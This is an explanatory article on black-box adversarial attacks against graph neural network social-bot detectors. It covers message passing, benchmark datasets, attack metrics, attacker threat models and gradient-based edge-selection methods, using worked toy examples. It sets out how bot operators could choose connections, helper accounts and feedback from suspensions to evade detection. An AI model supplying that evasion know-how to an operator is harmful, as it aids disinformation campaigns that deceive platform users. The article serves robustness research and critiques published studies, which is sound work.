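# Black-box adversarial attacks on graph neural network bot detectors

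## How does a graph neural network detect bots, and what can change its verdict?

A social bot is a social media account run by software. Platforms and researchers worry about bots that spread disinformation or interfere in elections, often while posing as ordinary people. A graph neural network (GNN) bot detector classifies an account as bot or human using the profile and posts of that account and of the accounts it is connected to. In a black-box adversarial attack, someone who doesn't know the detector's architecture or parameters tries to change its label for an account from bot to human. Researchers study these attacks mostly to test robustness, since a detector that does well on ordinary bots may fail on a bot whose operator chose its connections to avoid detection.

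GNN detectors came out of an arms race between bot operators and the people trying to detect them. *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which presents a large dataset and compares 35 detectors, describes the earlier stages. The first detectors fed hand-picked numbers such as follower counts to a standard classifier, and bot operators learned to adjust those numbers. Later detectors analysed the text of posts, and operators diluted their malicious posts with ordinary ones copied from real users. Connections between accounts looked harder to fake. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), points out that a fake account can send a friend request but the recipient decides whether to accept it. On a platform with one-way follows, a bot can follow someone without their consent, so only the follows it receives depend on other accounts' decisions.

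### Message passing

The detector's input is a graph in which each account is a node and each follow is a directed edge. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. *BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced one of the most frequently attacked detectors, builds these features from four sources. The first two are the account's profile description and its tweets, which a pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, converts into vectors. The other two are a set of six numerical properties, such as followers, likes and days active, and a set of eleven categorical ones, such as whether the account is verified and whether it still has the default picture.

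A GNN then updates every node's vector by mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. This step is message passing. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCTRL*, give its general form, which in slightly adapted notation is

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\left(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : (v,u) \in E\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of account $v$ after $l$ rounds, $E$ is the set of edges, and AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, for example by averaging them. The operation $\oplus$ joins that result to the account's own vector, for example by addition, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the last round, a final layer converts the account's vector into a probability that the account is a bot.

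With one round of message passing, the verdict depends on the account and its direct neighbours. Each further round adds accounts one step further away, so in BotRGCN, which uses two rounds, the verdict also depends on the neighbours' neighbours.

### Relational detectors: BotRGCN, Simple-HGN and RGT

Following somebody and being followed are different kinds of evidence, so BotRGCN keeps two lists of neighbours for each account and learns a separate set of weights for each list. In the notation of the general formula, its update rule is

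$$h_v^{(l)} = W_{\text{self}}\, h_v^{(l-1)} + W_{\text{out}}\, \bar{h}_{\text{out}(v)}^{(l-1)} + W_{\text{in}}\, \bar{h}_{\text{in}(v)}^{(l-1)}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{out}(v)}$ is the average vector of the accounts that $v$ follows, $\bar{h}_{\text{in}(v)}$ is the average vector of its followers, and the matrices $W$ hold the weights that training sets. Taking a separate average for each relation has a consequence for attacks. If a bot follows ten accounts and has a single follower, each followed account supplies a tenth of the "following" average, while the lone follower supplies the whole of the "follower" average. One new edge can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many edges of the same type the account already has.

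Simple-HGN (S-HGN in some papers) builds on the graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of averaging them equally. It adds a learned vector for each edge type and shortcut connections that carry information forward from earlier layers. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021) introduced the relational graph transformer (RGT), which applies transformer-style attention within each relation, then uses a second attention step to weigh the relations against each other. In the paper's ablation test, which removes components one at a time, the graph with both follower and following edges gave better results than any reduced version.

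In the TwiBot-22 comparison, Feng and colleagues replaced the graph layers of BotRGCN with two ordinary neural-network layers that used the same account features. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.6% on one dataset (TwiBot-20) and from 79.7% to 75.4% on another (TwiBot-22). So most of the accuracy comes from profile and text, and the connections between accounts add a few percentage points. An attacker who changes those connections could have a larger effect, because the few points are an average over accounts whose connections nobody chose in order to fool this detector.

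### A toy detector

A much simpler toy detector can illustrate the mechanism. It would give every account a suspicion value between 0 and 1, based on its profile and posts. It would then average the values of an account and its neighbours, ignoring the direction of edges, and label the account a bot if the average is 0.5 or more.

A bot with a value of 0.9 might have two neighbours with values of 0.8 and 0.7. Its score is the average, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80, so the verdict is "bot". Connecting it to humans, each with a value of 0.1, lowers the score.

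| Edges added to humans | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 / 3 | 0.80 | bot |
| 1 | 2.5 / 4 | 0.625 | bot |
| 2 | 2.6 / 5 | 0.52 | bot |
| 3 | 2.7 / 6 | 0.45 | human |

The third edge flips the verdict, although nothing about the bot's own profile or behaviour has changed.

Disguising the profile would not have been enough. Even with a flawless profile value of 0, the bot would score (0 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5 and still be classified as a bot. This resistance to disguise is the appeal of using the graph. Having more existing connections also makes a bot's score harder to change. If the same bot had twenty neighbours averaging 0.75, it would need fourteen human edges to bring its score below 0.5.

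### Ways to change the verdict

The additions in the table are an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input of a trained detector whose parameters stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes the training data instead. If the toy detector had learned its threshold of 0.5 from labelled examples, an attacker could corrupt enough of them to raise the threshold to 0.85. The bot at 0.80 would then go undetected, with none of its edges changed. Most work on attacking bot detectors concerns evasion.

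Attacks also differ in what they change. Edge editing adds or removes an existing account's connections, while node injection adds a new account with its own features and connections. The new account can be a helper or the bot that is supposed to escape detection. As helpers, three new accounts with values of 0.1, each connected to the toy bot, have the same effect as the three humans. Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026) inject the bot itself in *BOCLOAK*, their study of attacks on five GNN detectors. A new bot has no past connections to outweigh, so in the toy, a bot at 0.9 needs only two human edges to reach 0.37.

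Every attack has a budget, the largest number of edges, accounts or queries it may use. Changing the verdict on the toy bot takes a budget of three edge edits, since the best score an attacker can reach with two, including deletions, is 0.52. An attack within budget may still be infeasible. A real bot operator can follow strangers but cannot make them follow back, a limit the toy example leaves out because it ignores edge direction.

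### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from a few public datasets. Four of them are listed below, with sizes reported by Feng and colleagues for the first three and by Mukherjee and colleagues for BotSim-24.

| Dataset | Labelled humans | Labelled bots | Share of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 1,950 | 3,351 | 63% |
| TwiBot-20 | 5,237 | 6,589 | 56% |
| TwiBot-22 | 860,057 | 139,943 | 14% |
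| BotSim-24 | 1,907 | 1,000 | 34% |

MGTAB is a further Twitter benchmark, with several kinds of relation between accounts.

Cresci-15 contains early spam bots and fake followers. In the version that Mukherjee and colleagues use, a bot has 0.22 connections on average, so at least three quarters of the bots have none. A GNN has no neighbours to aggregate for those accounts and classifies them on their own features alone. The first edge an attacker adds to such an account then makes up its entire neighbourhood. High attack success on Cresci-15 may partly reflect this sparsity.

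TwiBot-20 has 11,826 labelled accounts in a network of 229,580 accounts. The graph used in the BotRGCN experiments has 227,979 edges, about one per account. The labels come from crowdsourcing, which is noisy.

TwiBot-22 is the largest, but most of its 170 million edges link tweets to their authors or to hashtags. Only about 3.7 million, or 2%, are follows between users. Experts labelled 1,000 accounts by hand, and Feng and colleagues labelled the rest by combining eight hand-written rules with the outputs of seven classifiers. Three of those classifiers were GNNs, including the type used in BotRGCN, so part of a GNN detector's score on TwiBot-22 may come from agreeing with older GNNs. The final labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of a held-out sample, so some of the "bots" in an attack experiment are probably people.

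BotSim-24 is a simulation in which large language models control the bots. Its bots are well connected, averaging 19 connections each, which makes it a useful contrast to Cresci-15.

Hays and Schutzman (2023) raise a more general doubt in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained shallow decision trees, which apply a short chain of yes/no rules to a few features, and came close to the best published scores on most available bot datasets. Models trained on some datasets then did poorly on others, even when the training data combined several. They conclude that high scores owe more to how each dataset was collected and labelled than to real differences between bots and humans. The TwiBot-22 experiments partly counter this, because BotRGCN performed best of the models compared when trained on one community of users and tested on another.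 But those communities all come from the same collection and labelling procedure, so the objection mostly stands.

### Detection before any attack

Accuracy is the share of all accounts that the detector labels correctly. Recall on bots is the share of actual bots that it labels as bots, and precision is the share of accounts it labels as bots that are bots. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The table gives accuracy and F1 from the 2022 comparison by Feng and colleagues, and newer F1 scores that Mukherjee and colleagues measured before their attacks. All values are percentages.

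| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy (2022) | F1 (2022) | F1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | BotRGCN | 96.5 | 97.3 | 98 |
| | Simple-HGN | 96.7 | 97.5 | 97 |
| | RGT | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97 |
| TwiBot-20 | BotRGCN | 85.8 | 87.3 | – |
| | Simple-HGN | 86.7 | 88.2 | – |
| | RGT | 86.6 | 88.0 | – |
| TwiBot-22 | BotRGCN | 79.7 | 57.5 | 58 |
| | Simple-HGN | 76.7 | 45.4 | 58 |
| | RGT | 76.5 | 42.9 | 42 |
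| BotSim-24 | BotRGCN | – | – | 96 |
| | Simple-HGN | – | – | 92 |
| | RGT | – | – | 93 |

The two Simple-HGN results on TwiBot-22 differ by almost 13 points, so a small gap between two detectors' scores is probably weak evidence that one is better.

An accuracy near 80% on TwiBot-22 sounds respectable until one asks how many bots the detector catches. The table has no column for recall, but accuracy and F1 together come close to fixing it. Let $E$ be the share of wrong verdicts and $TP$ the share of evaluated accounts that are bots with a bot verdict. Then

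$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E} \quad\text{and so}\quad TP = \frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)}$$

For BotRGCN on TwiBot-22 in 2022, $E$ is 0.203 and $F_1$ is 0.575, so $TP$ is about 0.137. Recall is $TP$ divided by the share of bots among the evaluated accounts. That share cannot be the dataset's 14%, because a clustering baseline in the same comparison had an accuracy of 30.4% and an $F_1$ of 45.3%. By the same formula, the bots it correctly identified made up 28.8% of the evaluated accounts, so at least that share were bots. BotRGCN's recall was therefore at most about 48%. By the same calculation, recall was at most about 34% for Simple-HGN and 31% for RGT.

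So even without an attack, the best of these three detectors misses more than half of the bots in the largest dataset. Recall is much higher on TwiBot-20, where the same arithmetic gives 88% to 89% for all three, if the evaluated accounts have the same share of bots as the dataset. On Cresci-15, an F1 above 97% requires a recall of at least 94%.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted the bots that BotRGCN caught and missed on TwiBot-22, grouped by the type of connection they have. BotRGCN missed 4,590 of the 6,475 bots with at least one human follower (71%) and 485 of the 945 with at least one bot follower (51%). The paper's text puts the effect of a single human follower at 81.5%, which does not match its counts. The counts fit the toy detector, in which human neighbours lower the score, but they show only a correlation. Bots that attract human followers may also have more convincing profiles.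 To separate the effect of followers from that of profiles, an experimenter has to change the edges and hold everything else fixed, as an edge-editing attack does.

### Measuring the success of an attack

Papers on attacks report three measures that are easy to confuse. Accuracy loss is the drop in accuracy over all evaluated accounts. It suits attacks meant to degrade a detector across the whole graph, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from attacks on chosen accounts. It is nearly useless for attacks on chosen accounts, because an attacker who flips the verdict on all 50 targets in an evaluation of 10,000 accounts lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

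Attack success rate is the share of targets for which the attack reaches its goal, so it depends on which accounts count as targets. For flip rate, the targets are bots that the detector correctly identified before the attack, and the rate is the share of them that the attack causes it to classify as human. Mukherjee and colleagues use this measure, which they call "misclassification rate", on samples of 50 such bots.

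A bot that the detector missed before the attack must not count as a success for the attack. Suppose a detector catches 48 of 100 bots, roughly BotRGCN's ceiling on TwiBot-22. An attack then edits the connections of all 100 and flips 12 of the 48 to a human verdict. The flip rate is 12 / 48, or 25%. If "success" only means that a bot has a human verdict afterwards, the rate is 64%, because it includes the 52 bots that the detector had already missed. By that definition, even an attack that changed nothing would have a 52% success rate, although its flip rate would be zero. If these bots make up 29% of the evaluated accounts, the 12 flips lower accuracy by about 3.5 points.

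Flip rate also misses bots that evaded detection before the attack but that a clumsy edit exposes. It should be reported with clean recall, the share of bots detected before the attack, because a flip rate of 90% would concern nearly every bot in Cresci-15 but fewer than half of those in TwiBot-22.

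## What can an attacker know, observe and control?

To flip the toy bot's verdict with exactly three edges, the attacker has to know the averaging rule, the threshold and the suspicion value of every account involved, and has to be able to create the three connections. A threat model is a study's assumptions about what the attacker knows beforehand, what feedback the detector gives, what the attacker can change, and the budget for those changes. "Black-box" means only that the attacker doesn't know the detector's architecture and parameters, so two black-box attacks can differ in almost everything else.

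Five published attacks differ widely in what the attacker knows, observes and controls. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) hides a target bot by adding one helper account near it. The attacker designs the helper on a substitute model trained to stand in for the hidden detector. RoBCTRL (Yang and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to choose connections for a group of bots. BOCLOAK (Mukherjee and colleagues) imitates the neighbourhoods of bots that the detector has missed. GAFSI, from *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses controlled accounts to share posts and change the verdict on a news item. TEANI, from *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025), was proposed for graphs in general and learns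 from the detector's answers to queries.

### Knowledge

In all five attacks, the attacker cannot see the detector's architecture or parameters. But the three attacks on bot detectors let the attacker see the social graph. Wang and colleagues assume that the network around the target bot is public and that the attacker can collect it automatically. Mukherjee and colleagues give the attacker the detector's own training graph. Yang and colleagues give the attacker all posts, account metadata and friendships. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which calls earlier attacks unrealistic partly because bot developers cannot access the entire network structure.

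An attacker can't identify the bots from the graph alone and needs ground-truth labels. These differ from the detector's verdicts. For example, a bot that the detector misses has the true label "bot" but the verdict "human". RoBCTRL's attacker has the true labels of some users, and BOCLOAK's has those of the training graph. Wang and colleagues don't list labels among the attacker's knowledge, but they train their substitute model by comparing its predictions with the true labels, so in practice their attacker needs them too.

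BOCLOAK depends especially heavily on labels. Its description of each neighbour records whether that neighbour is a human or a bot. The attack also searches the labelled humans for the one whose neighbourhood most resembles a given bot's. Wrong labels would therefore distort both the neighbourhood descriptions and the choice of which human to compare with the bot.

An attacker may also need to know how the detector processes features, because two detectors could convert the same profile into different numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly give the attacker the "feature schema", the list of profile, content and connection data that the detector uses. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the substitute uses the same kinds of input as the detectors it stands in for: descriptions, tweets, numerical properties and categorical properties. The substitute therefore resembles those detectors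 more closely than "unknown architecture" might suggest.

An attack that computes the ideal helper account as a vector inside the substitute must also turn that vector into an account that can be registered. Wang and colleagues train an extra module to convert the vector into account properties. They found text too hard to recover, so they set the helper's text features to zero, which only works as intended if the hidden detector also represents missing text as zeros. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), the attacker instead writes the new node's raw text with the help of a large language model and leaves the conversion to the detector, which requires less knowledge of how the detector processes features.

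In GAFSI, the attacker does not know how the detector turns platform data into a graph, whereas the three bot attacks assume this is known. One fake-news detector may connect users to the news they share, another may connect news items that have users in common, and a third may build a tree of posts for each item. Zhu and colleagues write the detector's graph as $G_s = r(G)$, where $G$ is the visible record of users, news, posts and shares and $r$ is the hidden construction rule. An edge computed for one of these graphs may have no counterpart in another, so the attacker changes $G$ itself by adding shares, and the detector applies $r$ to the result.

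An attacker trying to evade a bot detector may not know which graph the detector uses. BotRGCN uses follow relationships, but a platform's own detector might also use replies, or login records that no outsider can see. A threat model that gives the attacker access to "the graph" assumes that the detector uses the same one.

### Feedback from the detector

A score query returns the detector's class probability, and a label-only query returns only the verdict. In the toy example, where the third human connection flips the verdict, an attacker who sees scores learns after the first connection that the change is helping, while an attacker who sees only labels sees no change until the third.

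Queries are adaptive if the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next one. TEANI uses adaptive queries. According to its abstract, query results alone guide its learning procedure, but the abstract doesn't distinguish between scores and labels. A query-free attack sends no queries to the deployed detector. Wang and colleagues instead use the output of their substitute, and GAFSI uses its substitutes' gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. RoBCTRL gives its learning agents a reward of +1 when a substitute misclassifies the target and −1 when it doesn't.

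Under their stated assumptions, none of the three attacks on bot detectors sends adaptive queries to the deployed detector. Mukherjee and colleagues specify that BOCLOAK's attacker cannot query the model, but the pseudocode in their appendix takes the detector's predicted labels as input and uses them to find bots labeled "human". After each trial edit, it also checks the edited bot's predicted label and records a success if it is no longer "bot". Outside a simulation, each such check would amount to a label-only query. I would therefore call BOCLOAK gradient-free and score-free, but not query-free as implemented.

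### Suspensions as feedback

As an alternative to queries, BOCLOAK describes an attacker who watches which accounts the platform flags or removes and which stay active, partly through metadata such as account age. Yang and colleagues also mention suspension alerts as feedback that a realistic attacker might observe, although RoBCTRL doesn't learn from them.

A suspension gives an attacker poor label-only feedback. The platform may take days or months to act on a verdict, and the bot may have changed its connections by then. The suspension may also have a cause other than the detector, such as user complaints or a breach of an unrelated rule. If the bot is not suspended, the detector may have missed it, or the platform may not have acted yet.

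Suppose, hypothetically, that while an attacker watches, a platform suspends 60% of the accounts its detector flags and 10% of the others for unrelated reasons. If the detector flags half of the attacker's bots, flagged bots make up 86% of the suspended ones (0.30 / 0.35) and 31% of those still active (0.20 / 0.65). Suspensions therefore give the attacker less information than direct label-only queries, which would show exactly which bots were flagged.

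Comparing two ways of connecting a bot also becomes harder. If the detector flags 50% of bots with one pattern and 20% with the other, the suspension rates are 35% and 20%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15, so an attacker would need nearly four times as many accounts to detect it with the same confidence.

An attacker who uses accounts to test the detector loses each one that is suspended. Mukherjee and colleagues add that one flagged bot can trigger bans of the accounts connected to it. They also limit how often their attack copies any one bot that the detector missed, because a platform that later detects the original might recognise the copies.

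BOCLOAK's experiments replace observed suspensions with the predictions of a trained detector, which the attacker gets immediately, free of charge and without error. This attacker therefore has much better information than the one in the written threat model, and the experiments don't show how well the attack would work with real suspension data.

### Control and the follow-back constraint

Many general attacks on GNNs can add or remove any edge in the graph. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) argues for node injection instead, on the grounds that attackers often lack the privileges to alter existing data. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, likewise let the attacker add a few nodes but not alter the existing structure. On a social platform, a bot operator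 lacks the privileges to edit other people's connections but can change whom its own accounts follow, so edge editing is feasible if it is limited to those accounts.

An attacker also has limited control over features. They can choose a username or a biography but can't make a new account old. Mukherjee and colleagues let the attacker assign only non-temporal features, and Wang and colleagues keep their helper account much younger than the average account in either of their datasets.

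Control over edges depends on direction, since an operator cannot make strangers follow its bot back. Mukherjee and colleagues express such limits as a feasible set, the set of all changes that an attack is allowed to make. For an attacker's account $v$ and a budget of $B$ edges, it is, in slightly adapted notation,

$$\mathcal{F}(B) = \left\{\Delta E \subseteq (\{v\}\times V)\cup(V\times\{v\}) \;:\; |\Delta E|\le B,\ \Psi(\Delta E)\le 0\right\}$$

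Here $V$ is the set of accounts and an edge $(a,b)$ means that $a$ follows $b$. The set $\Delta E$ contains the edges that the attacker adds or removes, all of which must begin or end at $v$. The function $\Psi$ stands for plausibility conditions on direction and timing. The follow-back constraint is one of these conditions. If $\Delta E^{+}$ contains the added edges and $H$ is the set of humans, BOCLOAK's procedure enforces

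$$\Delta E^{+}\cap (H\times\{v\}) = \varnothing$$

so no human may become a new follower of $v$. New follows from bots remain possible, including bots that belong to somebody else. That is looser than the written threat model, in which the attacker cannot force follow-backs from existing users. A stricter rule would replace $H$ with $V\setminus C$, where $C$ is the set of accounts that the attacker controls. Only the attacker's own accounts could then become new followers.

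To show why direction matters, we now have the toy detector take separate averages over the accounts that a bot follows and over its followers, as BotRGCN does. The bot's score is the mean of its own value, the "following" average and the "follower" average. The bot has a value of 0.9, follows two accounts with values of 0.8 and 0.7, and has one follower with a value of 0.8. Its score is (0.9 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.82.

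| What the attacker may add | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Any edge to or from humans with a value of 0.1 | Falls just below 0.5 with seven edges: four follows and three followers |
| Only follows to those humans | Never falls below 0.6, however many the bot follows |
| Those follows, plus followers from the attacker's own accounts with a value of 0.3 | Can approach 0.43 with enough edges |

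Under the follow-back constraint, this bot can't hide through its own follows alone, even with a larger budget, because those follows never change the follower average. Additional accounts help if they look human enough, because an operator can make its own accounts follow one another.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of permitted edge. Their helper has no followers and follows only one account, either the target bot or one of its direct neighbours. RoBCTRL treats all relationships as a single type of edge, so its threat model has no separate rule for follow-backs. It only requires each new edge to have a controlled bot at one end. The constraint hardly affects GAFSI, because the attack uses sharing, which needs no reciprocal action from another user.

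### Comparing the five threat models

The table lists the assumptions as stated, with one addition for Wang and colleagues. "Feedback" means feedback from the deployed detector or its platform, not from a substitute.

| Attack | Knowledge | Feedback | Control | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Crawlable social network; true labels also needed for training the substitute | None | One new account and its follow | One account and one edge per target |
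| RoBCTRL, Yang and colleagues | All posts, metadata and friendships; some true labels | None used | Edges between controlled bots and other users | Limits on generated accounts and on total edges |
| BOCLOAK, Mukherjee and colleagues | Training graph, its true labels and the feature schema | No queries; flagged, removed and surviving accounts | Non-temporal features and edges of one bot, without forced follow-backs | Edges per target: 1, 3 or 5 in the editing tests |
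| GAFSI, Zhu and colleagues | Users, news, posts and shares, but not the detector's graph construction | None | New posts by controlled accounts that share existing content | Number of new shares |
| TEANI, Zhao and Zhang | No knowledge of the architecture | Query results | New nodes and their features | A limit on the injection |

Neither TEANI nor the query-free attacks assume a weaker attacker overall. TEANI needs to query the detector and see its verdicts, whereas RoBCTRL needs no verdicts but an enormous amount of data about the network. A platform that never reveals verdicts would stop TEANI but not affect RoBCTRL, while hiding friend lists would directly hinder RoBCTRL. A claim that a detector is "robust to black-box attacks" therefore means little unless it specifies which of these attackers the test used.

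Budgets are equally hard to compare. BOCLOAK's editing tests allow at most five edges per target, while RoBCTRL has a budget for the whole graph. On TwiBot-20, Yang and colleagues set that budget to 4% of the existing edges, which is about 9,100 new edges, or 46 for each of the 200 bots the attacker controls. (This doesn't match their other description of the budget as one to three times the number of labelled accounts, which would be at least 11,826 edges.) On the sparse Cresci-15 graph, their budget of 15% is only about 2,100 edges, or 11 per bot. A percentage of the graph can therefore mislead readers about how many edges each bot adds.

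The attacker's budget should include the number of attempts as well as the number of edited edges. An attack that tries 100 edits of one edge each and keeps the one that works has an edge budget of one and a query budget of 100. BOCLOAK's pseudocode has a separate parameter for the number of trials, so its edge budget alone doesn't measure how much information the attack uses.

### How much of the graph can an outsider collect?

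All three attacks on bot detectors assume that the attacker can crawl the platform, which has probably become less realistic since researchers collected the standard datasets. Wang and colleagues built their account features from properties available directly through Twitter's API, the interface programs use to request data. In 2023, Twitter, now X, withdrew the free API access that academic researchers had relied on. Yang and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues assume access and run their experiments on existing datasets. The threat models don't show how complete a graph an outsider could collect from X or another major platform in 2025 or 2026, which is an empirical question.

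Restricted access would affect some of these assumptions more than others. An operator can always see whom its own bot follows and normally who follows it. If the detector uses one round of message passing, the operator then needs only to read those neighbours' profiles and posts. With two rounds, as in BotRGCN, it also needs the neighbours' connections. In TwiBot-22, an average bot has 3.6 connections and an average account has 6.7, so there are roughly 24 two-step paths from the bot if its neighbours are typical. In BotSim-24, the averages are 19 and 45, which gives roughly 870 paths. A limit on requests that hardly matters for the TwiBot-22 bot could therefore leave large gaps in what the operator knows about the BotSim-24 bot's neighbourhood.

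A partial crawl of the network may be enough to train an attack. Wang and colleagues divided part of TwiBot-22 into five subgraphs of about 50,000 accounts each, trained their attack on one and tested it on the others. Average success rates changed by about one percentage point at most. The experiment didn't test a crawl with missing edges, though, because the attack still received the features of the target and its neighbours as they appear in the dataset.

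RoBCTRL's assumption that the attacker can see all posts, metadata and friendships is much harder to justify. Its agents choose actions using a summary of the entire graph, and an outsider with access to only part of the network would compute a different summary. The attack might still work, but an experiment with complete data can't show whether it would.

Labels may be the hardest part to obtain. Even a perfect crawl of accounts and connections doesn't show which accounts are bots. An operator knows which accounts are its own bots, but these are a small and unrepresentative sample. Both the substitute model of Wang and colleagues and BOCLOAK's comparison of neighbourhoods also require labelled humans, which the operator's bots don't provide. An old public dataset could fill the gap only if its bots and humans still resemble those that the deployed detector classifies.

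## How do gradient attacks on graphs work, and what do they lose when the model is hidden?

A bot operator who can see the whole follow graph in TwiBot-20 still has about two quadrillion ways to choose three new accounts for one bot to follow, too many to try one by one. Gradient attacks shorten the search by using a model's equations to estimate which connections would change its output most. The exact calculation requires the detector's architecture and parameters, so Yang and colleagues consider these attacks useless against a hidden bot detector.

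### The attack as an optimisation problem

The follow graph can be written as an adjacency matrix $A$ with one row and one column per account. The entry $A_{vu}$ is 1 if account $v$ follows account $u$, and 0 otherwise. An evasion attack on a target bot $v$ looks for a changed matrix $A'$ that solves

$$\max_{A'\in\{0,1\}^{n\times n}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A',X)_v\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|A'-A\|_0\le B$$

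Here $f_\theta$ is the trained detector with fixed parameters $\theta$, $X$ contains the account features, $n$ is the number of accounts, $B$ is the budget, and $\|A'-A\|_0$ counts the changed entries. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the detector's output is. If $p$ is the probability the detector assigns to "bot", a common choice is $\mathcal{L}=-\ln p$. Lowering the toy bot's score from 0.80 to 0.45 raises this loss from 0.22 to 0.80.

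A gradient gives the effect of very small changes. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly darker, but a bot either follows an account or it doesn't, so each possible edge in the graph is either 1 or 0. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting malicious edges, points out that this restriction prevents gradient methods from solving the problem directly. The paper assumes an attacker with full white-box access, so the difficulty exists even when nothing about the detector is hidden. Gradient attacks get around it by treating each possible edge as a weight between 0 and 1. They differ mainly in how they convert the weights back into whole edges.

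### The gradient for one edge

BotRGCN averages the accounts that a bot follows separately from its followers. With one round of message passing and no nonlinear function, the detector's raw output $z$ for bot $v$ is

$$z = a^\top\left(W_{\text{self}}\,x_v + W_{\text{out}}\,\bar{x}_{\text{out}} + W_{\text{in}}\,\bar{x}_{\text{in}}\right),\qquad \bar{x}_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_u A_{vu}\,x_u}{d},\qquad d=\sum_u A_{vu}$$

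where $x_u$ is the feature vector of account $u$, $a$ holds the weights of the final layer and $d$ is the number of accounts that the bot follows. The probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A new follow changes both the numerator and the denominator of the average, so by the quotient rule

$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}_{\text{out}}}{\partial A_{vu}}=\frac{x_u-\bar{x}_{\text{out}}}{d}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. Multiplying the pieces together gives the gradient for one edge:

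$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{vu}}=-(1-p)\;\frac{a^\top W_{\text{out}}\,(x_u-\bar{x}_{\text{out}})}{d}$$

The gradient is near zero for an account that resembles the average of the accounts the bot already follows, because following it would hardly change that average. The gradient also shrinks as the bot follows more accounts. If the bot follows nobody, $d$ is zero and the gradient is undefined, so an attack on the isolated bots in Cresci-15 needs a rule for handling the first edge.

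A second round of message passing adds more terms, but the attacker doesn't have to derive them by hand. The software used to train neural networks can compute the gradients for many candidate edges in a single backward pass, whereas testing the edges separately would take one run of the detector for each.

The toy detector shows how good the resulting estimate is. If the bot gets a connection of weight $w$ to an account with suspicion value $h$, its score and the slope of that score are

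$$s(w)=\frac{2.4+wh}{3+w},\qquad s'(w)=\frac{3h-2.4}{(3+w)^2},\qquad s'(0)=\frac{h-0.8}{3}$$

For a human with $h=0.1$, the slope at $w=0$ is −0.233. Extending that slope to a whole edge predicts a score of 0.567, but the true score is 0.625. The prediction overstates the drop because each bit of added weight lowers the score less than the one before. For a bot with a value of 0.9 and no neighbours, the same method predicts 0.10, but the true score is 0.50, which still counts as "bot".

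### FGA: choose the largest gradient

*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces the fast gradient attack (FGA), which uses these slopes to choose which edges to add or delete. FGA first trains a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), a basic GNN with a single type of undirected edge. It then computes the gradient of the target's loss for every pair of nodes and averages the values for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, since the graph is undirected. Adding an edge should raise the loss if its gradient is positive, and deleting it should do so if the gradient is negative. FGA skips impossible edits, such as adding an edge that already exists, and makes the remaining edit with the largest absolute gradient. It recomputes all the gradients after each edit and stops when it reaches its budget.

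On the toy bot, with several humans at 0.1 to choose from, FGA would proceed as follows.

| Edge to a human | Slope before the edit | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.233 | 0.567 | 0.625 |
| Second | −0.131 | 0.494 | 0.520 |
| Third | −0.084 | 0.436 | 0.450 |

After the second edge, the attacker would expect the account to pass as human, but the detector would still label it a bot. Recomputing the gradients keeps such errors from accumulating. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes FGA as a single-step attack that takes all its edits from one gradient calculation. In the toy example, that version would predict a score of 0.10 after three edges instead of the true 0.45.

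The gradient's errors can lead FGA to choose the wrong edit because they don't affect all candidates equally. In the toy example, the gradient overstates the benefit of additions and understates that of deletions. Suppose the bot's two neighbours have values of 1.0 and 0.5, so that its score is again 0.80. Deleting the neighbour at 1.0 lowers the score to 0.70, while adding another account at 0.5 lowers it only to 0.725. The gradient predicts 0.733 for the deletion and 0.70 for the addition, so FGA would choose the addition, which is the worse edit.

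### Integrated gradients: follow the whole path

Sometimes the gradient at the starting point contains no information. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ReLU, a common nonlinear function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's output rises by 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient at 0 is computed as 0.

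Their integrated-gradients attack (IGA) averages the slope over the path between "no edge" and "edge" instead of relying on the starting point. For the toy human at 0.1, the exact average is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{0.3-2.4}{(3+w)^2}\,dw = -0.175$$

and 0.80 − 0.175 is the true score of 0.625. A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at several points. With 20 steps, the prediction is 0.628.

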